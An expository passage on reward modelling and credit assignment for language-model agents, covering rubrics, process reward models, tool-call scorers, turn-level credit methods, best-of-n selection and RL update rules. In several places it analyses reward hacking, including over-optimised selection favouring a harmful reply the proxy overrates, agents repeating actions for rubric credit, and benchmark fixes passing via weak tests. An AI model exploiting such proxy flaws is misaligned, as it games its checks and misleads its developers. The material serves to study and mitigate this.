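With equal weights, X would score 0.5 and Y 0.75, so the ranking depends on the weights. Somebody has to choose the weights, and a long list of minor criteria can easily outweigh the one that matters.

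Even the weighted score is too high for Y. A customer who has been told that no refund is due has little use for a deadline or a form. If those two criteria counted only when the first was met, Y would get credit only for politeness and score 0.1. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GEAR that models such dependencies, because treating related criteria as independent gives credit for work that rests on a mistake.

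Rubrics make the standard explicit and let developers see which criterion a reply failed. However, people or a language model must write the criteria, sometimes a new set for each prompt, and the judge must make several decisions per reply. Rubrics typically err by leaving out a criterion. The airline rubric, for example, does not penalise a made-up phone number, so a reply that contains one could still get full marks.

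### When a program can check the answer

A verifiable reward comes from a check that needs no learned judge. A program compares a maths answer with the known solution, or runs new code against unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works as intended. Where such a check exists, it usually uses less compute and gives much more consistent scores than a generative judge. It also does not favour long or confident answers.

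Liu, Xu and colleagues point out two limits of checking outputs against a reference answer or a working test. Somebody must already have a problem that comes with one, and most checks return only a pass or a fail at the end. Many tasks, such as comforting a grieving friend or writing a business plan, have no such check. Others can be only partly checked. For example, tests can show that code runs correctly on the cases they cover, but not that another programmer could maintain it.

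Checks have errors too. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, cites evidence that a substantial share of the reported fixes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, succeeded because of weak tests or solutions that had leaked into the training data.

Verifiable and learned rewards are often used together. The +1 and −1 rewards used to train DeepSeek-GRM were verifiable because a program could compare the judge's ranking with the one recorded in the preference data. Once trained, the judge could score replies for which no such check existed.

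### Scoring the answer or scoring the steps

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. A process reward model scores each step. The difference is easy to see in a faulty solution to a sum about a coat that costs $80, with 25% off and then 10% tax:

1. The discount is 25% of $80, which is $20.
2. The reduced price is $80 − $20 = $50.
3. The tax is 10% of $50, which is $5.
4. The total is $55.

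The right total is $66, so the outcome label is "wrong". That label applies equally to the correct first step and the subtraction error in step 2. Step labels can locate the error in step 2, but the labeller then has to decide how to mark steps 3 and 4, which follow correctly from a wrong number.

Like outcome models, process models usually learn from right-or-wrong labels. If $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and $r_i$ is the model's estimated probability that step $i$ is correct, the loss for a solution with $n$ steps is

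$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\hat{y}_i \ln r_i + (1-\hat{y}_i)\ln(1-r_i)\big].$$

If step 2 of a solution is wrong but a process model gives it a 90% chance of being correct, the loss from that step is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.3. If the model gives it a 10% chance, the loss is $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.11. An outcome model uses the same formula with a single term for the whole solution.

Researchers introduced outcome models for maths problems in 2021 and 2022. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI argued for scoring steps, using PRM800K, a large dataset in which people had marked individual steps of maths solutions. These labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for ways to produce them automatically.

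One popular method has a language model finish the solution many times from a given step, then scores the step by the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If seven out of ten attempts that continue from step 1 of the coat problem reach $66, step 1 gets a value of 0.7. If only one in ten recovers from the error in step 2, that step gets 0.1. This takes no human labour, but the model must write ten solutions for every step. The score is closer to a value function, which predicts future reward, than to a judgement of whether the step is correct. Restating the question is a correct step that may bring the solution no closer, and a wrong step may do little harm if the model usually notices the mistake.

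The evidence for step scores is mixed. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that process models are better than outcome models at ranking several finished solutions to a problem, but no better as a source of reward during reinforcement learning. They think this is probably because process models have too little training data, which makes their scores noisy on the new reasoning an agent produces as it learns.

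### Scoring a tool call

When agents use software, reward models can also score individual tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to a program, such as asking a booking system for a table for six at 7 p.m. It is shorter than a full task and more exact than a paragraph of advice. A reward model trained on conversation may not lower the score if the agent requests a table for five instead of six.

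Two groups independently built reward models for tool calls in 2025, and both named them ToolRM. At IBM, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025, *ToolRM*) used a scalar head. They ran 11 open models on existing tool-use tasks, kept the wrong calls, and paired them with the correct ones to make 180,000 training examples. When their largest reward model, with 14 billion parameters, picked the best of 32 calls from an agent with 0.6 billion parameters, average accuracy on five tests rose from 39.5% to 64.4%. That was slightly better than the 63.8% achieved by an agent with 32 billion parameters that answered once.

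The results were less consistent when a task took several turns. One 8-billion-parameter agent trained specifically for tool use improved on single-turn tasks but fell from 67% to 61.6% on multi-turn ones. Some weaker agents improved on both. A reward model that compares calls one at a time can prefer a call that looks right in isolation but causes problems later, although Agarwal and colleagues did not establish that this was the cause. They suggest that future versions should account for the state of the tools and the environment.

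The other ToolRM, from *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025), is a generative model that reads two candidate calls, writes an evaluation of each and names the better one. Li, Tu and colleagues first trained a judge to score one call at a time, but it learned to imitate the spread of scores in the training data without learning to analyse the calls.

A rule produced the labels. If the correct booking has a restaurant, a time and a party of six, a call with the right restaurant and time but a party of five matches two of the three details and scores 0.67. A call that makes the wrong number of requests scores 0. In each pair, the call with the higher score is labelled as better. Training on about 30,000 such pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a harder test from 57.6% to 71.9%. The best existing scalar model, trained on 2.4 million preference pairs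 in conversation, code and maths, scored 71.2%.

These two figures aren't directly comparable because the generative judge faced a stricter test. A generative judge can be swayed by which call it reads first, so Li and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and counted it correct only if it was right both times. A scalar model scores each call separately, so it needed only one correct comparison. Random guessing would get 25% on the first test and 50% on the second. The new judge's lead is therefore probably larger than 0.7 points.

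An agent can also use written critiques to revise its output. When an agent revised its calls after criticism from ToolRM, accuracy was 11.4 points higher than without a critic. With the same judge before its special training, accuracy was only 2 points lower than with ToolRM, though the judge wrote nearly three times as much.

### Which turn deserves the credit?

A research agent may search, open pages and run code dozens of times before it answers. If the answer is wrong, developers can't tell from a single final score which of those turns caused the failure. Working out how much each decision contributed to the result is called the credit-assignment problem. Chen and colleagues found throughout their survey that the longer the task, the less developers can learn from a single pass or fail, and the more effort researchers put into scoring the steps.

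In this invented trajectory, an agent has to find the year a building's architect died. It finds the right page, but then leaves it and gives the year the architect's son died. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts, scoring 1 for each of two successes and 0 for each failure. A common training method subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a failed attempt gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$, and every turn in it receives that same number.

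| Turn | What happens | Remaining gap | Final score only | Turn-level credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4.0 | | |
| 1 | A search finds a page that names the architect | 2.0 | −0.58 | +0.69 |
| 2 | The agent repeats the same search | 2.0 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 3 | The agent opens the architect's biography, which gives the year | 0.5 | −0.58 | +1.39 |
| 4 | The agent opens a page about the architect's son, who had the same name | 1.0 | −0.58 | −0.69 |

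Training on the final score discourages opening the biography exactly as much as opening the wrong page. The two actions get different turn-level scores, which come from applying a formula in *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) to made-up gaps.

### Turn scores from a known answer

TRACE needs a question with a known short answer, which the agent never sees. After each turn, the method takes everything the agent has done and read so far and measures how likely the reference policy, a frozen copy of the agent from before training, would be to write the correct answer next. The gap $d$ is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of the answer's word fragments, plus 0.1. A gap of 4.0 corresponds to a probability of roughly 2% per fragment, and a gap of 0.5 to 67%. The credit for a turn that changes the gap from $d_k$ to $d_{k+1}$ is

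$$\delta_k = \ln\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

Turn 1 halves the gap and receives a credit of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Turn 3 cuts the gap to a quarter of its previous size and receives twice as much. Repeating a search leaves the gap unchanged and receives no credit. The four credits add up to $\ln(4.0/1.0) = 1.39$. This total depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent cannot raise it by adding pointless searches.

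This simple version gives no credit to a search that only turns up a link, even if opening that link makes the answer likely. Tao and colleagues therefore give each turn some credit for the progress made in the next two, and pass some of the final score back to the last few turns. Both changes weaken the guarantee against padding.

The final score counts for more than the turn scores because the published settings multiply the turn credit by 0.2 before adding it. Without the sharing between turns, opening the biography would get $-0.58 + 0.2 \times 1.39 = -0.30$, and opening the wrong page would get −0.72. Both numbers are negative, so in a failed attempt like this one, the method still discourages useful turns, but less strongly. If all eight attempts had failed, the final scores would be identical and contribute nothing, so the biography turn would get +0.28 from its turn credit alone.

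Tao and colleagues trained two agents on synthetic research questions, with up to 60 tool calls per attempt, and tested them on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's score from 7.2% to 35.6%. An identical agent trained on final scores alone reached 30.0%, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning in general, and the turn scores added 5.6 points. The turn scores added 6.2 points for the 30-billion-parameter agent, raising its score from 36.4% to 42.6%.

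The method was also sensitive to its settings. When the researchers spread the credit over too many later turns, accuracy fell to 28.9%, lower than with training on final scores alone. They generally ran each variant once, so differences of about a point mean little. A more basic limit is that the method needs a short known answer. A repair to a large program might change many files and could be written well in many ways, so, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, the likelihood of one particular version would be a poor measure of progress.

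### Turn scores from a rubric

TRCA gets its turn scores from a rubric instead of a known answer. Zhang and colleagues focused on the start of training, when an agent almost never succeeds. In a sample of a small model's attempts, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts at the same task contained no success. An agent trained on final scores learns nothing from such a group. But people and a language model examined the failed attempts and judged that 72.2% of the actions still held useful information, such as a valid command or some progress on the task.

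Before training, a language model writes three kinds of criteria for each type of task. Evidence criteria reward the agent for finding relevant information, execution criteria reward it for completing a necessary part of the task, and invalidity criteria penalise commands the environment can't carry out. During training, the method scores each turn from the observable change it made, without calling a judge model.

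Take the task of putting a clean mug on a desk, with three execution criteria: pick up the mug, clean it, and put it down in the right place. If together they are worth 0.6, each is worth 0.2. TRCA calculates two scores for every turn. The first gives 0.2 whenever a turn meets a criterion, and the second gives 0.2 only the first time. The two are then mixed, with a weight of 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second:

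- Cleaning the mug for the first time earns $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.20$.
- Cleaning it again earns $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.04$.

Before any further processing, five unnecessary washes would thus earn as much as one new achievement. Putting all the weight on the second score would prevent this, but that score also ignores invalid commands. When Zhang and colleagues tried this weighting, their smaller agent's success rate fell from 92.0% to 88.3%.

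An agent with 7 billion parameters trained with TRCA succeeded on 94.5% of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents complete chores by typing commands. This was the average over three training runs, compared with 83.3% for a standard method that used only final scores. The best rival method for assigning credit to steps reached 93.3%, a difference within the variation between runs. TRCA had a clearer advantage on WebShop, a simulated online store, where it completed 83.8% of purchases correctly, compared with 80.3% for the same rival.

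A rubric for progress depends on assumptions about what progress looks like. Chen and colleagues warn that the step-level signals used to train agents may share these assumptions with the signals used to evaluate them. If both counted every new piece of evidence as progress, an agent that collected evidence endlessly would score well in training and in testing. The TRCA and TRACE experiments avoid this problem because their tests count only final results.

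### Turn scores without a scorer

TRACE and TRCA score turns without training a separate reward model. *AttnSR* (2026) does the same, and it also needs no known answer or rubric. It uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text as it writes. If the agent's last step drew heavily on what it read in turn 3, and turn 3 drew on turn 1, the method traces those links backwards and gives both turns a share of the credit. Training already performs the calculations that produce these attention values.

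The shares determine where the credit goes, and the final result determines whether it is positive or negative. For a turn with share $p_k$, the added reward is

$$s_k = 0.25 \times C \times (R - \bar{R}) \times p_k,$$

where $R$ is the final score, $\bar{R}$ is a running average of final scores, and $C$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the attention pattern is clear and consistent. Suppose the average is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.5. A turn with a 60% share gets $0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.03$ if the attempt succeeds and −0.045 if it fails.

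Every earlier turn in a failed attempt therefore gets either a penalty or nothing, and the turn the agent drew on most gets the largest penalty. In the architect example, that turn could easily be the biography containing the right answer. Attention shows which text the model used in its calculations, but not whether using it was a good idea.

Even so, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with the method succeeded on 97.1% of 274 ALFWorld test tasks, compared with 91.2% for ordinary training on the final score, reducing failures from 24 to 8. A simpler scheme that gave more credit to later turns reached 92.3%, so rewarding turns by their position doesn't explain most of the gain.

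*AttnSR* also reports results for two methods that use a separate scorer. A trained step-level reward model reached 92.0%, and a language model judging each turn reached 96.7%, one task behind the attention method. Each of these figures comes from one training run. The results are good evidence that an agent can learn from turn-level rewards without a separate scorer, but they don't show that attention is a better source of credit than a capable judge.

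The advantage was also much smaller elsewhere. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, success rose from 28.6% to 30.9%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On WebShop, where the tasks are shorter, there was no detectable gain. The 97.1% cannot be compared with TRCA's 94.5%, even though both agents started from the same language model, because ordinary training with the same basic algorithm reached 91.2% in one project and 80.4% in the other. The setups must have differed in ways that matter more than the choice of credit method.

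The attention method divides up a final score that must come from elsewhere. In ALFWorld, the environment can supply it by checking with certainty whether the mug is on the desk. For a task such as writing a balanced research report, the score would have to come from a learned judge, and any error in that score would spread to every earlier turn that received a share.

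## Choosing among candidates by their scores

The simplest way to steer an agent with a score is to choose among its outputs. Best-of-n draws n candidates for the same prompt from the reference policy, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring candidate. The agent's weights don't change, so the method works even on a model that a developer can reach only through another company's interface. It uses a lot of computing, since best-of-64 generates 64 answers to deliver one.

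An early example is *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), in which a version of GPT-3 answered questions by searching the web through a text-based browser. The researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. When the reward model chose the best of 64 answers from the largest model, people preferred that answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. When the researchers instead trained the agent against the same reward model with reinforcement learning, people preferred its answers to those of the original agent 58% of the time. *WebGPT* suggests that selection did better partly because the web is unpredictable, and an agent with 64 attempts can visit many more pages before the reward model scores what it found.

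The reward model would have scored the best of 64 candidates above a single fresh sample far more often than 68% of the time. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best of n candidates outscores one fresh sample with a probability of at most $n/(n+1)$, and close to that when ties are rare. For n = 64, the limit is about 98%. Some of the difference comes from ordinary disagreement among people about close pairs, not from error in the reward model.

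### A good candidate has to be there, and the score has to find it

If the agent produces a good answer with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ candidates is good is $1-(1-p)^n$. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time will have a good answer among 16 candidates 81% of the time. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, 16 candidates raise the chance to only about 0.0016%, and if it never succeeds, more candidates won't help. Best-of-$n$ can make an output at most $n$ times as likely as it is in a single attempt.

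Picking out a good candidate is a separate problem from generating one. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) measured both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A coding agent built on the language model MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5% of them in one attempt. With three attempts per problem and a perfect judge to choose among them, it would have solved 82.2%. With the same language model as the judge, it solved 75.9%, a gain of only 0.4 percentage points out of a possible 6.7, at 3.5 times the cost.

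### How far selection moves the policy

Best-of-n changes how often each output reaches the user without changing the weights, so it has a KL divergence from the reference policy. This divergence depends on how much selection changes each output's probability. Let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score below a given output. If that output is among the $n$ candidates, it is selected only if the other $n-1$ all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. It could be any of the $n$ candidates, so selection multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$. With $n = 10$, an output at the 90th percentile becomes 3.9 times as likely, and a median output becomes 0.02 times as likely.

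The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that win. The average of $\ln u$ among winners is $-1/n$, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 4.5 nats for n = 256 and 10 nats for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues used to test their fitted over-optimisation curves. The divergence grows slowly, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in n. The formula doesn't depend on the reward model, so selecting with an excellent scorer moves the policy as far as selecting with a worthless one.

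The formula is exact in the ideal case where no two candidates are ever identical or tied. In general it is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami and colleagues proved, though researchers had often treated it as exact. Their counterexample has two equally likely replies, one with a higher score. Even if best-of-n always returned the higher-scoring one, the divergence would be only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 4.5 for n = 256 and keeps growing with n. They also show that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely reply, so it is usually tiny for long replies. If no reply has a probability above one in a billion, the formula is off by at most 0.00013 nats at n = 256.

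### The three-reply example

The earlier example had a poor reply A (60% of samples), a good reply B (39%) and a rare, harmful reply C (1%) that the reward model scored highest. Best-of-n returns A only if all n candidates are A, which has probability $0.6^n$. It returns C if at least one candidate is C, with probability $1-0.99^n$, and it returns B in the remaining cases, with probability $0.99^n-0.6^n$. Multiplying these by the true values of 0, −2 and 1 gives

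$$\text{expected true value} = 3(0.99^n) - 0.6^n - 2.$$

The same calculation with the proxy scores of 0, 3 and 1 gives $3 - 2(0.99^n) - 0.6^n$.

| n | Returns A | Returns B | Returns C | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 5% | 89% | 6% | 1.07 | 0.78 |
| 24 | 0% | 79% | 21% | 1.43 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 63% | 2.27 | −0.90 |

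At first, selection helps because B replaces A. By n = 6, A is already rarely selected, and each further candidate adds almost a percentage point to the chance of drawing C. From n = 24 onwards, the user would be better off with the agent's first reply, although the proxy score is still rising.

The reward model is the same in every row, and it would do well on an ordinary test. If developers drew two replies at random and used it to pick the better one, it would be wrong only when exactly one of them was C, or about 2% of the time. Best-of-100 makes this mistake far more often, because it picks C whenever at least one of the 100 replies is C.

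### Scoring unfinished work and proposed actions

Developers can also apply a score before an output is finished. In score-guided decoding, the agent drafts several versions of the next word or passage, a scorer rates each one, and the agent continues from a highly rated version. Beirami and colleagues note that doing this block by block generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and drift with about a tenth as many candidates. Tree search keeps several unfinished drafts going at once and, as Liu, Xu and colleagues describe it, uses the reward model's scores to choose which drafts to extend and which finished answer to return. *A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models* (Wu, 2025) classes these methods, best-of-n, and the use of feedback to revise a finished answer as "training-free" strategies.

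Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right half the time. A whole attempt succeeds about once in 1,000 tries, so three attempts contain a success only 0.3% of the time. If the agent instead proposes three versions of each step and a perfect scorer picks the best, each step succeeds 87.5% of the time and the whole task 26% of the time. Both methods generate 30 steps. The 26% figure depends on the scorer being perfect, and a real one may reject an unfinished draft that looks unpromising but would have ended well. The agent can't return to that draft unless the search kept a copy.

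When an agent uses tools, the scorer can rank proposed actions before the agent carries one out. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) compares two versions of best-of-3. In the step-level version, the agent proposes three actions at every step, and only the chosen one is executed and enters its history. In the trajectory-level version, the agent runs the whole task three times and a judge picks one result. The judge sees only the final answers for search tasks and only the code changes for some programming tasks. Ranking actions before execution has an advantage when an action is hard to undo, such as sending an email.

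Ranking alternative actions at every step is expensive, and Zou and colleagues found it unnecessary at most steps. They trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to score a coding agent's first proposal. If the score is high enough, the agent goes ahead. If not, it proposes alternatives, and the small model picks one. The agent generated alternatives at only 3.4% of steps. Its success rate rose from 75.5% to 77.2%, and its cost rose by 9%. When the agent's own language model compared three actions at every step, the success rate was 75.3% and the cost was 3.35 times the original.

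The gain of 1.7 points is modest compared with the reported spread of about one point either way. The researchers also tuned the threshold for a "high enough" score on 202 of the same 500 problems, and they counted the small model as free to run. More convincingly, a second agent, built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved by a similar amount (from 72.6% to 74.3%), although the small model was never trained on that agent's actions and the researchers didn't tune the threshold for it.

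### When is best-of-n the best choice?

The pattern in the three-reply example also occurs with real models. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, took three language models and stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 school maths problems. As n grew, the average score of the selected answer kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Developers therefore can't choose n from the score alone.

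Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what the right n depends on. One factor is coverage, which measures how readily the reference policy already produces the outputs of some better policy $\pi^*$:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

A low number is good. For a policy that always gave reply B, C is 1/0.39, or about 2.6. For one that always gave a reply the agent produces once in 1,000 attempts, C is 1,000. The other factor is $\varepsilon$, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reward model on the reference policy's outputs. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we leave out constants and a logarithm, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most about

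$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

As the pool grows, the first term shrinks because the pool is more likely to contain a good output, and the second term grows because the pool contains more outputs that the reward model scores far too high. With C = 10 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the sum is 0.20 at n = 100, 0.33 at n = 1,000 and 1.0 at n = 10,000, where the guarantee is useless. These numbers are upper bounds, so the real shortfall may be smaller, but Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which it grows with $\sqrt{n}$.

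They proved that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall much below $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n can match this if no single output of the better policy has a ratio far above the average. This holds for tasks with right and wrong answers when the better policy spreads its probability over the right ones. In general, the smallest shortfall that best-of-n can guarantee shrinks only with $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Ignoring coverage, an error of 0.001 gives a guaranteed shortfall of 0.01 for best-of-n, compared with 0.001 for the ideal method.

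Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to judging best-of-n by average true reward, because reward models learn from comparisons and there may be no meaningful "true reward" to average. They use the win rate instead, which is how often the selected output is better than an ordinary one, and prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure up to a logarithmic factor. This helps explain why such a simple method does so well in practice. But a win rate counts a narrow loss and a disaster equally. Reply C would lose to A and B just as often if its true value were −200, so the result is less reassuring where a rare output could do serious harm.

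According to both papers, best-of-n gets worse when n is too large. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. It also presents a theorem that expected true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. If the theorem holds, a developer who finds a peak doesn't need to look for a higher one.

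The paper states the theorem for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose there are four kinds of reply, with quality 0, 1, 0 and 1 from lowest-scoring to highest, and they make up 60%, 39%, just under 1% and 0.001% of samples. Expected quality rises from 0.39 at n = 1 to 0.89 at n = 6, falls to 0.01 at n = 1,000 and climbs to almost 1 at n = 1,000,000. The theorem holds when quality changes direction only once along the ranking, as in the three-reply example. The counterexample hardly matters in practice, since few developers would draw a million candidates to get past the dip.

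### Selecting less greedily

One remedy is to stop always taking the top score. InferenceTimePessimism, a method from Huang and colleagues, gives each output a weight proportional to its original probability times the amount by which its score exceeds a cutoff. With the cutoff at 0 in the three-reply example, A gets no weight, B gets 0.39 × 1 and C gets 0.01 × 3. The method then returns C about 7% of the time, for an expected true value of 0.79. Drawing more candidates brings the result closer to these figures, whereas best-of-n would end up returning C every time.

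Huang and colleagues tested this with 8,192 candidates per question and Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. On school maths with a weak reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection, while their method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the two largest of their four reward models, best-of-n improved accuracy by 12% to 13%, and their method did about the same. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since they used its best setting but didn't tune n for best-of-n. Their method looks most useful for limiting the harm from a poor reward model.

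Sriraman and Block propose a simpler method, picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of the candidates. Suppose the agent draws 600 replies in the three-reply example and returns one of the top 100. About six of those will be C and the rest B, so the expected true value is 0.82. Best-of-600 would almost certainly return C. The developer still has to choose the fraction well, because the top 1% would consist almost entirely of C.

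Khalaf and colleagues study soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the candidate's score. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the scores, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n. For a typical batch of 100 replies (60 A, 39 B and one C), setting $\lambda$ to 1 cuts the chance of returning C from 100% to 11%, but the poor reply A is then returned 32% of the time. They also introduce Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws a random number of candidates and has only one setting to tune.

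Their HedgeTune algorithm chooses the setting by estimating where true quality stops rising. It needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores, and the true scores might come from a stronger judge that is impractical for everyday use. In an artificial test, they made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of replies. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave an expected true reward 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. In some of their tests with trained reward models, the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, and the best setting was to ignore the proxy.

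Schweisthal and colleagues keep ordinary best-of-n and choose n from past data with only one rated reply per prompt. A company with such ratings from its users can draw extra, unrated replies to each prompt to estimate $u$, the share of replies that score below the rated one. It then weights the rating by $n u^{n-1}$, the factor by which best-of-n changes that reply's probability. With n = 10, the weighted average estimates how users would rate best-of-10 before the company deploys it. The full method adds a learned prediction of the ratings to reduce noise. When n is large, a few top-ranked replies get almost all the weight, so the estimate becomes unreliable where over-optimisation is most likely. Under the researchers' cautious rule, the company therefore chooses the n whose confidence interval for the improvement has the highest lower end. If that lower end is not above zero, the company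 uses the agent's first reply.

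## Training the agent on the score

Best-of-n generates and scores extra candidates for every prompt. Training does most of the computation in advance, changing the agent's weights so that a single reply tends to score well. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which repeats a small update many times.

### One update

In the three-reply example, the reward model gives the poor reply A a score of 0, the good reply B a score of 1 and the rare, harmful reply C a score of 3. Suppose the agent samples four replies to the prompt and happens to produce A, A, B and C. Their average score is 1. Subtracting the average from each score gives the replies' advantages, which are −1 for each A, 0 for B and +2 for C. The training algorithm then changes the agent's weights $\theta$ by

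$$\Delta\theta = \eta \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \hat{A}_j \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x).$$

Here $\hat{A}_j$ is the advantage of reply $y_j$, $G$ is the number of replies and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta$ is the direction of weight change that raises the reply's log probability fastest. The update therefore makes replies with above-average scores more likely and replies with below-average scores less likely.

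If the policy had one adjustable number for each reply, a step with $\eta = 0.4$ would lower A from 60% to 55% and raise B from 39% to 44% and C from 1% to 1.4%. B's probability rises even though its advantage is zero, because the probabilities must add up to 100% and A's has fallen. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so an update on one prompt also changes the replies to others.

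At first, only about 4% of groups of four contain a C, and in most of the others training makes B more likely. But C's share grows on average, so later groups contain it more often. The agent learns nothing from a group whose outputs all get the same score, which is one reason the spread of a reward model's scores matters as well as their accuracy.

Three algorithms for this step appear throughout the literature:

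- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a value function, uses its predictions in place of the group average, and limits how far one round of training can move the probability of each word fragment.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each reply with the average of the other replies in its group and treats the whole reply as a single action.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) divides each score's distance from the group average by the standard deviation, as in the architect example, and keeps PPO's limit on each step.

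| Reply | Score | Score minus average | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −1.33 | −0.82 |
| A | 0 | −1 | −1.33 | −0.82 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | +2 | +2.67 | +1.63 |

GRPO's division discards much of the information about how far ahead a reply is. In a group of A, A, A and B, the good reply B leads by one point and gets an advantage of 1.73, more than C gets here. It would also get 1.73 if it led by 0.01. The division limits the damage from one absurdly high score, but it also turns a trivial difference, which may be noise, into a full-sized update.

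PPO was the standard choice for years, although it can require four models in memory at once: the agent, the reference policy, the value function and the reward model. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that most of this machinery is unnecessary. PPO's safeguards suit agents that start from random weights and can easily be ruined by a bad update, whereas a pretrained language model already puts nearly all its probability on a few plausible next words. In their experiments, PPO's limit affected less than 5% of the loss, and removing it made no meaningful difference. A basic policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO beat PPO on every dataset and model they tried. The tasks were summaries and conversational replies, so the results may not apply to agents that make dozens of tool calls in an unpredictable environment.

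*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, again to save memory, since the value function is typically as large as the agent. Its 7-billion-parameter agent wrote 64 solutions to each maths question. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO on a much larger model.

### The objective and its optimum

If training only raised the score, it would end with C every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a perfect reward model wouldn't solve the whole problem. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, so an agent asked for a poem would always write the same one. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the reference policy. For each prompt, the objective is

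$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A short derivation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give in full in *Direct Preference Optimization*, finds the policy that maximises it. Both terms are averages over the policy's own replies, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

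The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

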